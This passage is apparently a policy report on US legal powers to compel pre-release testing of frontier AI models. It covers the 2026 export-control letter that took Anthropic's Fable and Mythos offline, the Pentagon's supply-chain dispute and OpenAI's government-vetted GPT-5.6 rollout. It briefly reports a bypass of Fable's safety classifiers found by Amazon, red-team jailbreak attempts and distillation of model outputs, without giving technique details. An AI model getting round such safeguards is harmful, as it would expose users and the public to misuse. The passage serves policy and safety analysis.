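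Congress also exempted personal communications and "informational materials" from IEEPA. Nobody yet knows whether a court would apply the exemption to model weights or to a model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 letter restricting foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, considers IEEPA an even weaker basis for such restrictions than export-control law, partly because of this exemption. In the government's favour, the essay notes that sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. The Treasury could therefore argue that paid access to a model is an ordinary commercial service. A user who pays for a model to write reports could reasonably respond that the reports are information.

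The Supreme Court's February 2026 tariff ruling made broad readings of IEEPA riskier. A testing condition is somewhat easier to defend than a tariff, because Congress expressly allowed the president to prohibit foreign transactions, and permitting a sale only after a test is arguably a milder version of a ban. This argument is weaker if the real aim is to control launches at home. A judge who saw that foreign sales were a pretext could fairly conclude that the president was using a trade law to regulate an American industry.

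The Communications Act is a much weaker candidate. Section 606(c) lets the president seize or shut down electronic "devices" in a national emergency, and Bullock and colleagues think the word might cover computers and servers. A president could then order a developer to switch off the machines running a dangerous model, and might offer to leave them on if the company agreed to a test. But the power to shut down equipment doesn't include a power to examine software. Shutting down a data centre could also cut off many customers unconnected with the model. Bullock and colleagues think this use unlikely, and Ball and Frazier dismiss both IEEPA and the Communications Act because courts would probably not accept such stretched readings.

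### Contract conditions and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government can set terms when it buys AI services, like any other customer. An agency could require a developer to submit each new model for testing before federal staff use it, or even before public release. Bullock and colleagues considered such conditions reasonably likely. A company that objected could give up the contract and release its model as planned, so the government's power depends on how much the company wants federal business.

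In 2026 the Pentagon put pressure on a supplier, Anthropic, over how the military could use its model, though not over pre-release testing. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon initially accepted Anthropic's ban on using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, but in January 2026 Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

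Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and demanded that the company accept the new terms by 27 February. He threatened to use the DPA if it did not. Other leading developers had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI for classified work as well. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

Hegseth then moved to exclude Claude instead of compelling Anthropic to supply it. On 3 March he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the later court opinion. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that calling Anthropic a supply-chain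 risk was hard to reconcile with threatening to compel it to supply something essential to national defence.

The government relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled one of them unlawful. She found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, not because it had grounds to expect sabotage. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported on 25 September that her ruling was still in effect.

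That day the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which the Pentagon had made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform military tasks, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority also rejected the company's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

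On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

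If the September ruling stands, the Pentagon could probably make a similar case against a supplier that refused testing. Officials have at least as much reason to doubt the reliability of a model they cannot examine as of one whose restrictions they know. Such a case would put pressure on any company that sells to the military, and on defence contractors that use its models for Pentagon work.

But the Pentagon could not use the designation to make Anthropic hand over a model or delay a public launch. Anthropic gave Mythos, its most dangerous model, to its private partners in April, a month after the removal order, while the Pentagon was removing the company's products. Ball and Frazier report that the White House also negotiated early access for the federal government.

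The failed threat is also weak evidence of whether the DPA could support a testing order. Hegseth never put his legal theory before a judge, and he was asking for much more than a tester would. Anthropic would have had to let the military use Claude throughout the contract for purposes the company opposed. A request for a month's access to look for security flaws would be easier to justify and harder for a company to refuse on principle.

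### How clearly Congress must speak

Mark and Scher think an approval system for AI models would need new legislation, mainly because of the major questions doctrine, under which judges are reluctant to find very large powers in general wording. None of the statutes above mentions AI models.

The doctrine matters less for a smaller demand. Rozenshtein observes that Congress plainly authorised some compulsion in the DPA, so a company could not argue that the statute allows none. He thinks the government's position weakens as its demands move away from priority access to existing products. An order to test one model, tied to protecting particular military networks, would stay fairly close to that kind of access. A standing rule that every frontier developer must submit every new model would be much further away, even if each test were identical.

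Bullock and colleagues wrote their survey in July 2024, before the tariff ruling, and their openness to a partial licensing regime under IEEPA now looks somewhat optimistic. The ruling did not concern the DPA, whose language on priority contracts is more specific than IEEPA's word "regulate". A government lawyer choosing between the two statutes in spring 2026 would therefore have had good reason to prefer the DPA.

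### When a testing rule restricts speech

Even a clear statute would have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that block publication instead of punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher explain that a classic prior restraint is presumed unconstitutional. To justify one, the government must show that the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

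A ban on releasing untested models could be a prior restraint if a model counts as speech. The leading precedent concerns an encryption program called Snuffle. Its author, Bernstein, wanted to publish the code and discuss it at academic conferences, but the government required a licence. In the 1990s federal courts in California ruled for him, reasoning that source code can express ideas to other programmers. The Supreme Court never reviewed the case, so the rulings do not bind courts elsewhere.

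Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code, because programmers write and read code, while weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, and Bullock and colleagues also find the case for restricting weights stronger. A developer could reply that training a model involves choosing what it should say, much as an editor chooses articles. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that principle goes.

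Even if a court decided that releasing a model was speech, Mark and Scher think that an approval system could be lawful, because courts would treat it as an administrative prior restraint. Judges accept some such licensing systems if the procedures protect applicants well enough. Under Order 14409, however, the NSA has no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, and the threshold is classified. These features may be tolerable while testing is voluntary, but if it were compulsory, a developer could complain that officials could hold back its product indefinitely under a standard it could not see.

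Requiring companies to submit a model without delaying its release would largely avoid the problem. Officials could test the model while the company prepared for launch. Free speech objections would then focus on what the company had to do for the testers. Rozenshtein thought that forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without its limits on weapons and surveillance might compel the company to express values it rejects. Giving officials private access to an existing version seems much less likely to raise that concern.

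### Whether a mandate was available

Ball and Frazier concluded that the president could probably not force developers into a review system and did not need to. Developers could agree to let CAISI test models two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found a serious danger, it could alert the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose director could draw on an emergency fund to help hospitals, local governments and others check their systems. The director would first have to find that a specific, significant incident was likely to occur "imminently". Ball and Frazier thought the mass release of a model like Mythos might well qualify.

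Bullock and colleagues were more hopeful about existing law, partly because they looked for any power that might contribute to oversight, and deliberately included some that would probably face serious legal challenges. They rated further use of DPA Titles I and III as "reasonably likely", but this was a forecast of what governments might try. They declined to estimate how a lawsuit would end, because that would depend on the details of each scheme.

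Ball and Frazier are persuasive about a general mandate, and Bullock and colleagues also thought that a comprehensive system would need new legislation. Ball and Frazier are less convincing on narrower orders, because they describe Title I as a power to prioritise and require defence contracts but do not consider whether a contract could be for access to a model. Rozenshtein's analysis from February suggests that such an order would at least be arguable. Trump therefore probably could not have required the whole industry to submit its models, but he might have obtained a single model under a carefully drafted DPA order. He would have risked losing in court, and perhaps also losing the company goodwill that makes a test useful.

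| Law or power | What it could compel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| DPA Title I | Early access to a named model under a priority contract | A company may not have to supply something it does not sell |
| DPA Title III | Testing as a condition of a subsidy or purchase | Companies can decline the money |
| DPA section 705 | Reports, including existing test results | Probably does not cover access to the model |
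| IEEPA | Testing before sales to foreign customers | Needs a foreign party and exempts informational materials |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Shutdown or seizure of devices, possibly including servers | Needs an emergency and contains no power to test |
| Federal contract conditions | Testing of a supplier's models | Affects only companies that want the contract |
| 2018 supply-chain law | Removal of a supplier from Pentagon systems and contractors' Pentagon work | Gives testers no access and does not stop a public launch |

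## The export-control letter to Anthropic, June 2026

Ten days after Trump signed Order 14409, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbade Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to its two newest models without a licence. He relied on export-control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals, rather than on any of the three statutes that Ball and Frazier had considered for a compulsory scheme in May. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer within hours, and the government took 18 days to withdraw the restrictions.

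### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with deliberately strict classifiers, which would block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

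According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before its launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. One unnamed person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). No law required such approval.

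Officials had considered export controls on Anthropic before this launch. In the preceding weeks, they had worried about a South Korean telecommunications company that Anthropic had given access to Mythos. Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*, reports that Anthropic revoked the company's access and the administration then held off on the controls.

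Soon after the release, Amazon told the government that its researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so officials had reason to take the warning seriously. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. He wrote that "until further notice" the company had to apply for "an individually-validated license" before any export of the two models, including access by foreign nationals inside the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the passage from a copy that Bloomberg obtained. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

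Lutnick required a licence for exports to any country, but he did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans at home. Within the United States, the ban depended on a person's nationality and immigration status, which a company cannot work out from where someone logs in. Anthropic could still serve an American student in Boston, for example, but not a French classmate on a student visa. Because the ban took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it suspended the models for everyone rather than risk criminal penalties. Its other models stayed online.

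The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) observed that this might shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, joined by Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. By then more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Trump refused a request from Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, to exempt the United Kingdom, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

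On 26 June Lutnick partly relented and let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). An annex named the organisations. Their foreign employees could use the model too, and Anthropic's own foreign staff regained access. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. He kept the ban on Fable, although Fable had the stronger safeguards. This makes some sense if he was concerned about the number of users, since officials could vet a hundred institutions but not the general public.

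Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day. He gave three commitments by Anthropic as his reasons: to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, citing a copy of the letter). Lutnick added that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

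Anthropic had meanwhile worked closely with the government to train a new classifier. By the company's figures, it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. The government's testers at CAISI examined both the new safeguards and the old ones, which Lutnick had found inadequate, and according to Anthropic they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

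The government still had a part in choosing who got Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with officials to extend access to the remaining Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad.

### Recklessness or misunderstanding

In his letter of 12 June, Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models. He did not mention Amazon's report or any failure by Anthropic to respond to it. The public therefore knows about the immediate cause only from interviews, social media posts and Anthropic's statements.

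A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Several sources told the channel the government had described Fable as the first test case for the new executive order. One of them said Anthropic then brushed off the government's initial concerns. David Sacks, by then outside government, gave a similar account, which Rozenshtein quotes. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused because it "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

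Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. In its statement that evening, it wrote that Lutnick had given no details of the national security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call from officials contained no details either, just a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes. The source denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix anything and claimed that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. (Gizmodo instead describes the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the directive. Both versions leave very little time to examine a technical report.)

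Both sides say that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable and that the company took the model down only after the letter arrived. They disagree about whether officials had explained enough for the company to judge the request. Outsiders cannot settle this because the only detailed accounts of the calls come from unnamed people.

On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger case about how serious Amazon's finding was. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full hacking abilities of the more powerful model. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government for about two weeks and concluded that the workaround had exposed no such abilities. It also found that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the results in the report. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal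 at stake. But the signatories of the open letter had also argued that such abilities were not unique to Anthropic's models, and the government had still given no official explanation when Duncan wrote on 18 June.

Some suspected the administration of acting on a grudge, because it had been fighting Anthropic over military use of Claude since the winter. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, celebrated the controls and wrote that they showed why the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order* quoted Senator Angus King as "a little skeptical" because of the administration's "otherwise announced antipathy to this company". Rozenshtein noted reports that officials had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking skills. But officials had backed down over the South Korean company once Anthropic acted, and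 they lifted the June controls in under three weeks. If they had mainly wanted to punish Anthropic, they would probably have kept the controls longer.

### How the licence requirement worked

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. BIS, the department's export-control office, exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations. A company usually looks up its product on a public control list to find out whether it needs a licence. Each entry lists the destinations that require one.

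The list was little help against Fable. In January 2025 the Biden administration's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) had added an entry for the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, but Trump's officials announced that May that they would not enforce the rule. Lutnick instead combined two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies from his letter.

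One is section 4817(b)(1) of the statute, which lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The other is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS send an "is-informed" letter telling one company that it now needs a licence for a specified export. BIS can do this privately, without first publishing a rule and inviting comments, and the requirement binds the company as soon as it receives the letter.

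BIS had used is-informed letters before, mostly to stop sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says these earlier letters were aimed at dealings with specific customers and were often a first step towards a public restriction. It calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

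Section 744.22 is also narrower than the ban Lutnick based on it. It concerns the risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in a few countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick required a licence for every foreign national. Harvard Law Review pointed out that he also did not identify what military-intelligence work Fable would assist.

The government could defend the wider ban as a guard against diversion, since a Chinese intelligence officer could get around a ban limited to a few countries by opening an account from Singapore or using someone else's name. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis, but knows of no earlier case in which BIS used these grounds to cover every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

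Lutnick used the deemed-export rule to cover people inside the United States. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the country counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, giving controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague on a work visa in San Francisco counts as exporting them to India. The rule does not treat American citizens or lawful permanent residents as foreign nationals.

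### Whether an answer from a chatbot is an export

The Indian colleague receives the designs and could take them home. A Fable user types a request and receives text, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. If this exchange is not an export, BIS had no authority to require a licence for it, however dangerous the model is.

Harvard Law Review argues that access to Fable is not a deemed export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that a release must reveal something about the technology. "Merely seeing an item briefly" does not necessarily qualify, and neither does "potential access". Fable's users never see its weights, design or source code. BIS had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. According to Mayer Brown, BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an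 export if no software or technology is transferred, and those opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

Commerce could reply that a model's answers reveal more than other software's output does. In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself had warned that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers were doing this to Claude. Repeated access could transfer part of what makes the model valuable without anyone copying the weights.

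The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's human-readable source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this with a lot of work, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. The essay doubts that the possibility of distillation should matter more than this possibility. The comparison works well as a reading of the regulations but is weaker on the facts, because Anthropic's warnings suggest that distillation is a practical problem. Even so, that problem would justify limits on bulk querying much better than a ban on a Canadian lawyer who asks Fable a few questions a day.

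Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. The House passed it in January 2026, and both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown read it as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked that authority under existing law. A court might give the bill only modest weight, since legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

Rozenshtein suggested a way to establish a release without arguing that access alone reveals the model. The regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer containing such information might therefore be controlled technology itself, and it leaves Anthropic's servers and reaches the user.

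This theory covers only some of Fable's answers. Anthropic might have exported controlled technology if Fable gave a user in Lyon a working attack on a bank's software, but not if it helped the same user with a wedding speech. To justify a complete ban, the government would have to show that Fable's filters let through so many dangerous answers that only a cut-off could stop them. Rozenshtein recognised this, and the two sides disagreed about whether the filters let through that many.

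Lutnick's wording creates a further difficulty because he required a licence for the models themselves, without mentioning their answers or naming any controlled item that the answers might help someone build. Harvard Law Review adds that answers the model has not yet written are at most potentially available to a user, which BIS had said was not enough.

| What the government treats as the export | Whom a ban could reach | Main difficulty |
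|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with the weights, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Particular answers | Foreign users who receive information needed for a controlled item | Covers few answers, and Lutnick named no such item |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS had long treated remote use of software as outside its rules |

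Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". On his reading, Anthropic could have complied by keeping the weights from foreigners, and left its chatbot running. He may be right, but a company threatened with prosecution would have needed great confidence in its lawyers to try this.

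Rozenshtein called the legal framework "at least" plausible on its face, while Harvard Law Review found its basis "novel and uncertain". These views are compatible because the restrictions differed in legal strength. BIS could probably have restricted foreign employees' access to the weights, and it had an arguable case for restricting answers that help build cyberweapons. The ban on all foreign use, which took Fable away from the public, had the weakest support and would have been at serious risk in court.

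### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic complied with the directive and negotiated, so the lawsuit came from one of its customers. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform around Fable. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive. The company also planned to seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026).

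Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under the Export Control Reform Act. It also relied on the exemption for "informational materials" in IEEPA, the emergency trade statute. The obvious reply to this second argument was that Lutnick had not invoked IEEPA. The first argument was more promising because it directly addressed whether remote access to a model is a release.

No judge decided the case, because Legion dropped it after the government lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice of 31 July from Legion's law firm. Shutzer, one of the firm's lawyers, said that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

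Anthropic had far more at stake than Legion but good reasons not to sue. It had confidentially filed for a public share offering and was already in court against the Pentagon. It also wanted its products back quickly, and a lawsuit might have lasted much longer than the negotiations. Other developers would face similar pressures. If officials lift each restriction within a few weeks, any lawsuit over it may end before a judge rules on the merits, and BIS can use the same legal theory again.

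### Testimony and letters from Congress

On 18 June, while both models were still offline, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what tests the decision was based on, whether officials had first invited Anthropic to fix the problem, and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities. They also asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, which they read section 4817 as requiring before the department identifies an emerging technology.

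Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, answered part of this at a House hearing in July. He testified that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said BIS does not necessarily follow the same process for is-informed letters. This may well be correct for section 744.22, the regulation that provides for such letters, but it does not answer the lawmakers' question about section 4817, on which Lutnick had also relied.

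Kessler declined to confirm that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had prompted the decision. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. He did not describe any test that CAISI had run before 12 June, so it is unclear from his answer whether anyone in government had measured how much the reported bypass added to an attacker's abilities.

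Five Democratic senators wrote to Lutnick and five other senior officials on 3 August, in a letter published by Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026). They asked what standards and legal authority would underlie any future restriction, and how a company could present evidence or appeal. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, and how officials would record model changes that they had informally asked a developer to make.

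The senators also argued that sudden bans would drive customers to Chinese models. As evidence, they cited a Chinese developer whose share price roughly doubled after the suspension. This is weak evidence, because share prices move for many reasons. But the concern is reasonable, since a business that depends on one American model now has to allow for losing it suddenly.

Republican reactions were mixed. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, told CyberScoop that the administration was right to treat advanced hacking abilities as a national security issue, but warned against putting American companies and defenders at a disadvantage. At the July hearing, Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national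 security".

### A way to stop a launch, without a way to test the model

Lutnick took a product away from hundreds of millions of people with one letter on a Friday evening, over Anthropic's objections. He needed no hearing, court order or agreement from other departments. Order 14409 gave officials no comparable power, and its clause against mandatory licensing covers only the order's own testing section. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Commerce Department acted before any tests under the order could begin.

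The letter affected American users only as a side effect. A developer able to verify nationality could have kept serving citizens and permanent residents inside the United States, so the same letter would do much less to a company with such checks. A letter sent while a model was still in development could do more, because foreign researchers work with the weights long before launch, and BIS has its best legal argument where someone actually receives the weights. It could disrupt the work of a laboratory that employs many foreigners, months before the public heard of the model.

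The provisions that Lutnick used would not have obliged Anthropic to submit a model for testing. BIS could ask for test results before it granted a licence, but a company that gave up its foreign users and removed foreign staff from the project would not need to apply. An applicant would not know what result to aim for, because the provisions set no level of hacking ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to export. The ban applied "until further notice", so officials had no deadline for finishing an assessment or lifting the ban. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter of 30 June did not fill these gaps. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls but set out no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm had acted for Legion and was hardly neutral, but the published terms support its description.

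Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complained that the government had no standard way to evaluate a model's risks and no proportionate remedy when it found one. When Anthropic restored Fable, it proposed part of an answer, a scale for the severity of jailbreaks that it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale considers how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little skill it needs, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's report would have scored low on added ability. Officials would have good reason to check the scoring themselves, since developers would be grading failures in their own products.

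The government did gain promises of more testing. For models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic promised officials expanded access to the model and its safeguards before release, technical staff to work beside the evaluators, and computing power for government tests. These commitments are useful because they address several of the needs that make pre-release testing depend on a developer's help. But Anthropic did not specify a minimum number of days for testing, and it left unclear who decides whether a model is advanced enough to qualify. It had also been sharing models with the government for nearly two years, and officials had already helped to test Fable, the model at issue in the letter. The letter therefore put pressure on a company that was already cooperating.

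At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation and asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. He did not claim a power to require testing. The threat to limit dissemination may persuade some developers to volunteer, but it could also make them more careful about what they show CAISI, which Kessler had just named as the office that assesses models for the department.

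The threat has limits abroad because BIS cannot recall weights that a foreign developer has already published, and Anthropic's tests suggest that at least one Chinese model could do what alarmed officials about Fable.

As of early December 2026, no second is-informed letter about an AI model appeared to be public. BIS does not publish these letters, so the public might not learn of one if the developer complied quietly. In June, Gizmodo cited a report that officials were considering a wider system of controls on AI models based on export law. The main AI export rule that followed took effect on 19 November and controls chips instead. It requires companies to get a licence to export advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to firms based in China and certain other countries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS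 Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

The November rule treats remote access as a use of exported chips, so BIS did not have to argue that sending a prompt to a model is an export. The rule also formally removed the Biden-era entry for model weights from the control list, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. To control another American model under export law, the government would therefore have to write a new rule or send another private letter.

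## OpenAI's restricted launch and the line between request and compulsion

Two weeks after the export-control letter to Anthropic, OpenAI also held back its newest models, though it had received no legal order. On 26 June 2026 it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations that the Trump administration had approved, and the public got access on 9 July. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, and the White House denied that anyone had needed permission. Critics described the arrangement as a licensing system with no basis in law.

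### Thirteen days of limited access

GPT-5.6 came in three versions: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI had planned to release all three to everyone at once. The White House asked it not to, through the Office of the National Cyber Director, under Sean Cairncross, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* said the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Officials had earlier stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more organisations, but its first partners already had the model.

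OpenAI had not tried to avoid the government before the request. The company wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic took its models offline.

On Wednesday 24 June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company would start with a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. He spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the same day. Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model, according to Axios. Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*, relaying a report by The Information, describes a call in which Lutnick advised against even the limited launch until other agencies had signed off. In a memo the next day,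 Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. He hoped a wider release would follow a couple of weeks later.

OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it. Its executives could not explain how the White House decided, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. AP (2026) put the number of approved customers at roughly 20 and reported that OpenAI had not named any.

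OpenAI's own tests partly support the comparison with Mythos. On ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. But when OpenAI tested Sol on the Firefox browser and on Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol fell short of the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. The comparison fits Terra less well, since OpenAI described that model as roughly equal to the existing GPT-5.5. The company did not explain why Terra and Luna needed the same limit as Sol.

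OpenAI complied but said it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It agreed because it thought complying was the strongest path to a broader release within weeks. Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*).

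CAISI ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light". OpenAI announced that night that it would launch on Thursday and immediately began widening the preview worldwide, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. A White House official rejected the description, telling Axios for *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

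Smillie (2026) reported in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* that OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders. On launch day, Altman told CNBC that the company had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did not describe the changes, so outsiders cannot judge whether the delay made the models safer. He thought government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next launch to go more smoothly.

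All of this happened outside the testing framework in Order 14409, which agencies had not yet finished. The restriction also came at a later stage than the early access the order describes. OpenAI's partners already had GPT-5.6, and the administration was influencing how long everyone else would wait, though the order gives officials no role in that decision.

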